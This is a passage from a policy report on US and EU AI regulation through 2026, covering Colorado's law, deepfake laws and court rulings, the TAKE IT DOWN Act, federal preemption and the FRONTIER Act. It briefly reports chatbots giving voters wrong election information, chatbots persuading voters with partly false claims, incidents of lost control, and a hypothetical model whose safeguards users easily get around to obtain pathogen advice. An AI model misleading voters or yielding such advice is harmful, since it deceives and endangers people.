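Rodriguez had worked with a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, to introduce identical bills in both states. As the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, announced he would veto the Connecticut bill, which then stalled. Rodriguez went ahead alone, although Polis's administration had asked him to settle for a task force.

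The two bills had the same text and the same kind of subject, so the governors' decisions best explain why only one became law. Resistance came from Republicans as well as Democrats. In March 2025 Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill. Connecticut did later pass an AI law, the CART Act. Its duties began on October 1, 2026, and include telling the state when layoffs involve AI, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

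### Whether allies or costs decided the outcome

A lack of allies from the safety side is a weak explanation for the Colorado law's difficulties. The bill passed in 2024 without them. Opponents of the August 2025 delay would have had to win over about a third of the 48 House members who voted for the delay. Safety groups also had no obvious influence over Polis, Weiser or the Justice Department. In California, the governor vetoed SB 1047 even though safety groups, unions and famous scientists supported it.

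An alliance might have mattered most in the liability talks. Safety advocates also want developers to be liable for the harm their systems cause, as the 2023 pause letter proposed. The August deal already had support from businesses, unions and consumer advocates, so pressure from safety advocates, whom AI developers take seriously, might have helped save it. Even if the deal had survived, it would have weakened the 2024 law, and the federal challenge would probably still have come.

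Organized business opposition explains much more. The law applied to banks, hospitals, schools, landlords and employers as well as AI companies, so it had opponents throughout the economy. The president of the Colorado Bankers Association told legislators that the 2025 revision would make banks notify customers whenever the banks blocked a card payment as suspected fraud. Business groups objected before each postponement, and the replacement law removed the assessments and reports they had found most burdensome.

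It is less clear how much compliance would have cost. Crenshaw complained in October 2026 that the state had published no quantitative estimate of the cost, even for the lighter rules. The companies that rejected the August deal objected to liability more than to paperwork, and the Justice Department's objection was ideological. The evidence therefore best supports the explanation that businesses organized against the law and persuaded the governor, whether or not their cost estimates were right.

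Voter hostility does not seem to have been a cause. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) reports that Manny Rutinel, who sponsored the 2024 law in the Colorado House, won a seat in Congress in November 2026 with AI accountability in his platform. Democrats did well across the country that day, so his victory does not show what voters thought of the law, but sponsoring it did not prevent him from taking the seat from a Republican.

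## Laws on deepfakes and AI misinformation

Critics of the extinction warnings often name misinformation among the harms that lawmakers neglect, yet legislators acted on it quickly. By December 2025, 26 American states had laws on political deepfakes, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in The Federalist (2026). These laws have run into the constitutional protection of speech, and judges have since blocked several of them. In contrast, a federal law against faked intimate images passed Congress almost unanimously, and the EU's labeling rules took effect in August 2026.

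### How labels work and fail

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person or event. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, for example, voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote.

A company whose software generates images can label them in two ways. It can add a watermark, which is a pattern in the image itself, such as small changes to the pixels that people cannot see but software can detect. It can also attach provenance data, a record of the tool that made the image and any later edits. This record carries a digital signature that reveals tampering. A social media platform can check uploaded images for either label and show viewers a notice.

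Watermarks and provenance data are easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't keep an image's provenance data, and cropping or compressing the image can weaken its watermark. Someone running an openly available model on their own computer can often turn watermarking off. Labels therefore work best when the person who made the content didn't intend to deceive anyone, and viewers who get used to labels may trust an unlabeled fake more. News agencies can also attach provenance data to real photographs to show that they are real.

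Safety and ethics advocates have agreed more about deepfakes than about most subjects. In 2023 the pause letter and the reply by Gebru and colleagues both included calls for ways to identify synthetic media. In February 2024 more than 400 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Joy Buolamwini, signed an open letter calling for laws against harmful deepfakes.

### California's election laws

On September 17, 2024, Governor Newsom signed AB 2839, which restricted distributing election deepfakes, and AB 2655, which regulated the platforms that carry them. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* recounts that the institute's lawyers sued minutes later on behalf of Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos. That July, Kohls had made a video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice and had her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". He labeled the video a parody, but Newsom said it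 should be illegal.

AB 2839 applied to realistic fakes that showed candidates saying or doing things they had not, if the fakes were reasonably likely to harm the candidates' reputation or electoral chances. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting equipment that could undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such material could sue the distributor. Satirists could publish it if they added a disclaimer.

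Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", as the Associated Press (2024) reported. In August 2025 he struck it down. His reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) went as follows:

1. The law restricted speech because of its topic and viewpoint. A fake that hurt a candidate was illegal, while one that flattered the candidate was not. A law of this kind has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning that it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.
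2. The exceptions for defamation and fraud did not save it, because it required only a likelihood of harm and let people sue who had suffered none.
3. California did have a compelling interest. Mendez accepted evidence that deepfakes can influence voters and even keep them from voting.
4. The state had not shown that milder measures would fail. It could have relied on defamation law, fact-checking and public education, let only the harmed candidates sue, or banned only false statements about matters such as when and where to vote.
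5. The disclaimer forced satirists to speak. It also had to be so large that it could fill the screen, and would "kill the joke".

Mendez thus agreed with the legislature that political deepfakes are dangerous. By his reasoning, a law limited to fakes that give voters the wrong election day might survive. But even narrow laws face some risk. In August 2026 a federal appeals court exempted a conservative group from Minnesota's law against election misinformation, which is not specific to AI, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026).

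AB 2655 failed for a different reason. It required platforms with at least a million users in California to let people report election deepfakes, respond to reports within 36 hours, and remove or label the fakes within 72 hours. Candidates and officials could ask a court to order a platform to comply. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as publishers of what their users post. Mendez ruled on August 5, 2025, that whether to remove or label a post is a publisher's decision, so a state could not penalize platforms for deciding differently than its law required. He did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the right to free speech.

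Ten months before the ruling, the law professor Eric Goldman's blog (2024) had argued that Section 230 overrode AB 2655. Musk's social media company also objects on practical grounds in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), arguing that platforms could be sued for removing too little but never for removing too much. A cautious platform would therefore delete lawful jokes as well. California has appealed, and the case appears to be still pending.

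Judges have reached similar conclusions elsewhere. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) describes a January ruling that Hawaii's law was too broad and too vague. Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law against one political committee. That month, Shapanka noted in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were still no federal rules on AI in elections.

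The dispute in California set privacy advocates against free-speech groups and platforms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, defended AB 2839 in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025). NetChoice, a trade association for online companies, also filed a brief in the trial court. On appeal, FIRE and TechFreedom, which oppose restrictions on online speech, supported the plaintiffs in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). The judgment on AB 2839 lists no brief from an AI safety organization.

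### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced it in 2024 with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

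Platforms had another year to prepare for the removal duty. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to take down an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request (Federal Trade Commission, 2026). The Commission enforces this part of the law. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

The FTC sent reminders to large platforms, including Meta and X, shortly before the Take It Down Act's deadline. It then warned 12 companies offering AI image tools that they seemed to lack a proper way to request removal, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*. In late September, the FTC was still inviting complaints from victims in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Most of the publicly reported action against platforms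 has consisted of warnings, but prosecutors have gone further with individuals. Developments Today's *A federal anti-deepfake regime is moving from statute to platform enforcement* identifies the first person convicted under the Act as an Ohio man who had used more than 120 AI platforms and models.

Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that people could use removal requests against lawful material, since the bill set no penalty for false requests. Platforms have only 48 hours to decide, which gives them good reason to delete material before checking whether a request is valid. Mendez objected to the same incentive in AB 2655, and the removal duty may still face a challenge in court.

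### The EU's labeling duty

Article 50 of the EU AI Act relies on disclosure instead of removal. Companies must tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and developers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose that it is artificial. For satire and art, the disclosure must not spoil the work, which partly answers Mendez's objection to California's disclaimer.

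These duties have applied since August 2, 2026, whether or not a system counts as high-risk (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Developers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output (Usercentrics, *The EU AI Act Deal*). It is too early to know whether the marks survive ordinary sharing online or whether viewers heed them.

### Why the laws fared differently

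| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Election deepfakes | Election deepfakes | Intimate images without consent, real or fake | AI-made media of all kinds |
| Main duty | Do not distribute; label satire | Platforms remove or label within 72 hours of a report | Do not publish; platforms remove within 48 hours of a request | Mark and disclose |
| Who can enforce it | Candidates, officials and anyone who received the material | Candidates and officials | Prosecutors and the FTC | Public authorities |
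| December 2026 | Struck down | Blocked, under appeal | In force | In force |

The subject matter of the laws explains the outcomes better than the strictness of their removal rules, since the federal deadline is shorter than California's. An intimate image has an identifiable victim, and publishing it adds little to public debate. A fake of a politician may be a lie, a joke or a criticism, and the officials who decide which it is may belong to that politician's party. Republicans and Democrats could also support a law on intimate images without wondering which party it would help at the next election.

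The choice of legislature also mattered, because Congress can make exceptions to the immunity it created in Section 230 and California cannot. Companies also had less reason to resist the federal bill, and Meta, Snap and X supported it. X backed the federal bill's 48-hour removal rule for intimate images while suing to stop California's 72-hour rule for political ones.

Safety and ethics organizations do not seem to have taken opposite sides on any of these laws. People concerned with present harms disagreed among themselves, because protecting someone's likeness can conflict with protecting speech. Broader support would not have saved AB 2839 in court, because strict scrutiny does not depend on how many groups support a law, but a broad coalition might have persuaded legislators to write a narrower bill. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is evidence against the argument that extinction warnings distract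 from present harms, at least for the harm it addresses, because it passed two years after those warnings became famous.

### How much AI misinformation has affected elections

Nobody knows whether AI-made misinformation has changed the result of an election. Researchers have instead measured how often chatbots give voters wrong information and how much they can change people's opinions.

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9 percent, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated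 answers about one time in three, Copilot about one in four and ChatGPT about one in ten. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported comparable results on the web version (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). A separate review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides found that chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48 percent (Wilkins, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*). Neither study shows how many people believed a wrong answer or failed to vote because of it. But the number exposed could be large, because 21 percent of adults told the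 Associated Press and NORC that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

Chatbots can also change voters' preferences. In experiments published in Nature in December 2025, researchers had chatbots argue for a leading candidate in the 2024 US election and in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted preferences more than video advertisements usually do, mainly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of it false. But participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which many voters would not do.

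Some researchers think the danger of deepfakes was overstated. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive. They argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, and that misinformation spreads mainly because people want to believe it. In the Hawaii case, the plaintiffs' expert pointed out that written misinformation can also be convincing and spread quickly, and that crowdsourced fact-checking reduces its reach.

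The state's expert replied that deepfakes are unusually realistic, stay in people's memories, and can spread too fast for corrections to catch up. A fake released the night before a close local election might also do damage that a worldwide survey would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from 2024, and the tools have improved since. Still, the evidence so far does not show the large number of decisive deepfakes that was predicted, and their skepticism looks reasonable.

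That skepticism applies less well to the chatbots' mistakes, because a voter who asks for a deadline wants the truth and has little reason to doubt the answer. None of the laws compared here would prevent such mistakes. The laws on fake recordings and intimate images don't cover a wrong deadline in a chatbot's reply, and Article 50 requires providers to disclose that a chatbot is a machine but doesn't require its answers to be correct.

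## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress passed Section 230, the statute that defeated California's removal rule for election deepfakes, in 1996 without AI in mind. Since 2025, however, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have deliberately tried to override state AI laws. The Senate rejected their first attempt, a ten-year moratorium that safety and ethics groups both opposed, by 99 votes to 1. Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state ones, which could divide those groups.

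### How a preemption clause works

A valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress often includes a clause describing the state laws it wants to displace, and courts decide whether a particular state law fits the description. Some federal laws set only a minimum. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives the example of the Clean Air Act, which lets states adopt stronger protections than the federal standard. Other federal laws set a standard that states may not exceed. A moratorium goes further, since it stops states from enforcing their laws and puts no federal rule in their place.

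The wording of the clause determines who loses. Suppose Congress were choosing between a ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, a ban on state laws against algorithmic discrimination, and a ban on all state AI laws except those that protect children. Four laws that states have passed would probably fare as follows:

| State law | Ban on regulating model development | Ban on laws against algorithmic discrimination | General ban that exempts child safety |
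|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's yearly audits of frontier developers | Overridden | Kept | Overridden |
| Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions | Landlord's duties kept, developer's in doubt | Duty of care overridden, notice and appeal probably kept | Overridden |
| California's limits on automated firing | Kept | Kept | Overridden |
| California's rules for companion chatbots | Mostly kept | Kept | Kept for children, in doubt for adults |

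Courts would decide the doubtful cases. The developer of a tenant-screening program could argue that Colorado's documentation duties regulate development, while the state could answer that they regulate the sale of a finished product. The word "specifically" would probably leave in place general laws that apply to AI, such as those on negligence.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill containing much of President Trump's agenda. The Center for American Progress quotes the original clause, which barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The last phrase extended the ban beyond frontier models to software that scores tenants or job applicants.

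The moratorium on state AI laws was in a budget bill because such a bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Otherwise, it would need 60 votes, as the Center for American Progress (2025) points out. But the Senate's rules restrict budget bills to spending and revenue. *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* includes bill text in which the moratorium directly follows provisions for modernizing the Commerce Department's computers, though it had little connection to them.

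The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. IAPP reported that the bill by then exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. A state could therefore still have prosecuted someone for using AI to commit a crime, but could not have fined a developer for skipping a safety test.

Supporters argued that companies could not cope with a different set of rules in every state. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said in Fortune (2025), "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states." In the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that contradictory state rules would hold the country back in competition with China. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the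 top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed it.

The argument that state laws create a patchwork is stronger for rules on automated decisions than for frontier model laws. New York and Illinois later took most of their frontier model definitions from California, so a developer that complies with one of these laws has done much of the work needed to comply with the others. Rules on automated decisions differ more from state to state and affect many more companies.

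Opposition came from both parties. Governor Newsom and a bipartisan group of 35 California legislators objected. Republican governors also objected, and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas later called the moratorium's defeat "a monumental win" for them, according to PBS. The national association of state legislatures warned that the House text would also "circumvent" states' authority over the permitting, construction and operation of data centers, according to Center for American Progress Action.

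Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also asked senators to remove the clause. One of them, Megan Garcia, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Cochrane (2025) made a similar case to Fox News's conservative audience in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*.

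Opponents of the moratorium included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and other unions, civil-rights groups, and safety-minded groups such as Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047. Anthropic's Dario Amodei criticized the moratorium in the New York Times. It covered nearly every kind of AI law, so each group stood to lose the laws it cared about, and they could all oppose it without agreeing on which AI risks matter most.

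### The failed compromise

Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium to fit the Senate's rules. His version would have required any state that wanted a share of new federal funds for extending broadband to stop enforcing its AI laws. The funds totaled $500 million, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

Cruz most needed to win over Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Tennessee has a large music industry and had passed a law in 2024 to protect performers from AI imitations of their voices. On the last weekend of June, the two senators agreed to cut the moratorium to five years. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the agreement would still have let states regulate child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and deceptive practices.

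The compromise resembled the general ban with a child-safety exemption. It would have spared laws on the causes with the most public support, but states that took the money still could not have enforced their laws on frontier models and discriminatory software. The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so a chatbot company could have challenged a child-safety law as too burdensome. IAPP reported that opponents argued the new version would still hurt consumers.

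Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than 24 hours. Blackburn said that until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy, it could not stop states from protecting people against companies that "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". In a speech on July 1, Blackburn said that the Senate "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", but that the states had done so.

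Blackburn then proposed removing the moratorium entirely, with Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and fellow Republican Susan Collins, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it at about 4:30 that morning. Only Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep the moratorium.

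The count overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause and blamed "outside interests" for the deal's failure. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) interprets the amendment as a sign that the compromise had collapsed, which left senators little reason to defend a moratorium that was going to fail. Some opponents of the moratorium also wanted national rules. Cantwell said the vote would allow work on "a new federal framework", CFO Dive reported.

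Safety and ethics groups were united, but they probably did not decide the outcome. Blackburn cited concerns about children, performers and conservatives, and Republican senators had more reason to listen to Republican governors than to either camp. The party also had almost no votes to spare. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the budget bill later passed the Senate by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The groups' refusal to settle for exemptions may still have mattered, because Blackburn would have found it easier to stand by the compromise if child-safety advocates had publicly welcomed it.

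### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order to pressure states over their AI laws. He could not cancel those laws by order, because preemption requires a federal statute or a rule that a statute authorizes. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Five months earlier, the Senate had removed a similar condition on money from the same broadband program from a bill.

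According to the order, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. When the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against that law, it relied mainly on equal protection rather than preemption. If a court strikes down a state law because it conflicts with a federal statute, the federal statute still applies, but a win on equal protection would have left Colorado with no rule of this kind and might have discouraged other states from passing one.

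A funding threat can work even if the government never withholds any money, since legislators may drop a bill to avoid the risk. This makes the threat's effect hard to measure. Colorado, for example, replaced its AI law five months after the order, but the pressure to change the law had begun in 2024.

The order also called for proposing that Congress pass a national law to override state AI laws, with an exemption for child safety. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026, asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but to leave them their general child protection laws and zoning powers. After the defeat of 2025, the administration was evidently trying to keep parents and local officials from joining the opposition.

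The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* pointed out that the order mostly left data centers to the states but allowed for "generally applicable permitting reforms" that would affect data centers. Congress passed a reform of that kind a year later.

### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) governs permits for energy and other infrastructure, not what AI systems may do. A bipartisan group of senators released it on September 30, 2026, after years of work on permitting. The Senate passed it on November 19 and the House on December 1. Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

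Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, nevertheless calls the law "very much a data center bill" because a power shortage is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure. The law speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews, makes it harder for a president to withdraw permits, and limits lawsuits outside the federal courts. DiGangi (2026), in *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks*, describes the new federal authority over stalled transmission lines.

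In *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the AI Now Institute called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. It argued that the bill preempts "the few levers" local, state and tribal authorities have to hold technology companies to account. It also said the bill would greatly expand data centers in exchange for "token ratepayer protections", meaning weak safeguards for households that pay electricity bills.

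Supporters replied that the law charges data centers for the grid upgrades they require. ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) quotes Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, who said this would end "data center free-loading." Clean-energy companies wanted the law because wind and solar farms depend on long transmission lines to reach cities. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a sympathetic guide, lists 12 subjects the bill covers, most of which concern projects other than data centers.

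*What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (Heatmap News, 2026) concluded that neither account is complete. Some supporters wrongly claimed that the bill would not help data centers at all. But "bailout" is a loose word for a bill that mainly offers AI companies speed. AI Now's point about preemption is stronger. A state that can delay a power line can demand something from the company that needs it, such as lower water use. If federal regulators can push the line through, the state loses some of that bargaining power, even though its AI laws remain in force. A separate House bill, the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act*, would forbid federal preemption of state and local siting rules for data centers on non-federal land.

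The protection for households may also shrink. On the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, by unanimous consent. It would exempt data centers that primarily provide internet access or other communications services from paying for some grid upgrades. In *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, Johnson (2026), a critic of the law, quotes an analysis by the environmental group Earthjustice, which was unsure of the effect but thought the exemption might cover all cloud services and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If it does, the protection for households could fairly be called "token". The House was due to vote on the bill in the week of December 7, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

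BAAJA divided people concerned with present harms. Most environmental groups opposed it, while clean-energy companies and labor groups supported it. Public hostility to data centers did not stop it either. Heatmap News found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose one near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier.

A wider alliance had a real chance of changing this result. The bill passed the House 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor, and would have failed if 37 supporters had switched sides. Safety advocates who want to slow the training of larger models had a reason to oppose faster construction of data centers. But the Democrats who voted for the bill could point to cleaner power and union jobs, and safety advocates could not have answered either point with an argument about extinction.

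### The bargain that the split makes possible

The 2025 moratorium contained nothing its opponents wanted, which made it easy for them to stay united. A federal standard could divide them by giving only some of them what they want. For example, Congress could require audits of frontier models, which safety advocates want, and in return override state laws on discriminatory hiring software, which ethics advocates want to keep. Conversely, a federal law on chatbots and children could replace state rules on catastrophic risk.

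The safety side has more to gain from such a deal. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they sell them nationwide, so one federal rule could achieve most of what the safety side wants. The ethics side depends more on the states, especially while the federal government opposes laws like Colorado's.

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which proposed a version of this trade. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In return, for three years states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Section 121, quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could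 Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that the draft left out most companies that only use AI.

The draft would have affected state laws that serve both the safety and ethics sides. Its ban on regulating development would have reached much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both serve the safety side. State rules on how employers and landlords use AI would mostly have survived. But Trahan's office said that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Gebru and colleagues had asked for this kind of disclosure in 2023. The draft might also have hindered state action against bias that arises in training, because developers could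 have argued that such rules regulate development.

| Group | Response to the June 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| A safety group quoted by Roll Call | Too little protection against the "dangers of advanced AI" |
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable" |
| More than 200 state lawmakers of both parties, from 42 states | Congress should not preempt state AI laws at all |
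| Labor unions and consumer advocates | Opposed |
| Industry groups | Some opposed |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports the safety group's complaint, and Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports the civil-rights objection and the lawmakers' letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and other subjects, released that letter, so a group with safety concerns helped defend state laws of every kind. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the preemption draft within hours of its publication.

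Neither side took the offer, but it did not severely test their unity, because safety advocates would have given up existing state laws for audits that some of them considered inadequate. A more generous offer might divide the two groups. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Safety advocates would find such an offer much harder to refuse, because it includes the power to block models that they lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

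The midterm elections made another plain moratorium less likely and a bargain more important. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so Republicans will no longer be able to put preemption into a budget bill on their own. Democrats won't be able to pass a national standard alone either, because they will have 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), four short of the 60 votes an ordinary bill needs.

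A federal minimum like the one in the Clean Air Act would avoid the trade, because states could keep stricter rules on both catastrophic risk and discrimination. But companies would have little reason to support it, since they want a federal law that frees them from state laws.

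## The AI safety bills in Congress in autumn 2026

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, included part of the June draft's bargain. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence, and Anthropic privately circulated its own draft. All three dealt mainly with the dangers of very capable AI, and none had become law by December 2026. The main obstacles were Republican objections in the Senate, a president who preferred voluntary commitments, and the approaching election. Some groups focused on present harms joined safety advocates in asking for stricter rules, while some critics on the left replied that existing laws were enough.

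### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53, and gives larger developers more duties:

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
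|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed organization to assess, at least every six months, whether the framework is good enough |

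The last duty addresses a weakness of the Illinois law, which lets a company pass its audit by complying fully with a weak framework. A new under secretary of commerce would license the assessors, who would have to show they are independent of the AI industry. The under secretary could revoke an assessor's license if models the assessor had approved turned out to be too risky.

Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. SB 1047, by contrast, would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill's test could let a developer defend a substantial chance of disaster by predicting large enough gains in medicine or economic growth, and both the benefits and the risk are hard to estimate.

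The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. Developers would have to report any loss of control, however small the damage, so the bill would probably have covered the break-ins of 2026. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited one of the break-ins in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) and said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors".

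As in California, the bill's size tests would exempt a well-funded company with almost no sales from the main duties, though the bill's revenue threshold is much lower. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if smaller models became dangerous.

### What the bill would do to state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. It would override most of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit requirements. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act's override covers fewer laws but has no end date.

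States could still protect children and regulate how employers, landlords and others use AI, including through civil-rights law. California's limits on automated firing would therefore survive. Its law on training-data summaries, which the June draft threatened, would probably survive too, because it does not concern catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could also choose to receive developers' reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

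Under the bill, safety advocates would thus gain federal audits and give up mainly their own state laws in exchange. Some were willing to consider such a trade. In a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a self-described "AI safety guy" credited both sponsors of the June draft with real compromises, Obernolte on oversight and Trahan on preemption.

The FRONTIER Act would change little for people concerned with present harms. It contains no duties on discrimination, labor or misinformation. The June draft had a section on the workforce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a study of content moderation and a duty to disclose AI-related mass layoffs among the draft's provisions. The FRONTIER Act omits all of these, along with the draft's protection for whistleblowers.

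Narrowing the bill may have been meant to help it pass. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, called it "not perfect" and "only the first step", and wanted something that could pass in the current Congress. But a narrow bill gives people who care about the omitted subjects no particular reason to lobby for it.

### How the government could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary the kind of power that SB 1047 left to the courts. Suppose a licensed assessor finds that a new model gives unpublished advice on making a pathogen more contagious, and that users can easily get around its safeguards. The process would be:

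1. The assessor refers the case to the secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, then may suspend the model with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. If the danger is too urgent for notice, the order can come first.
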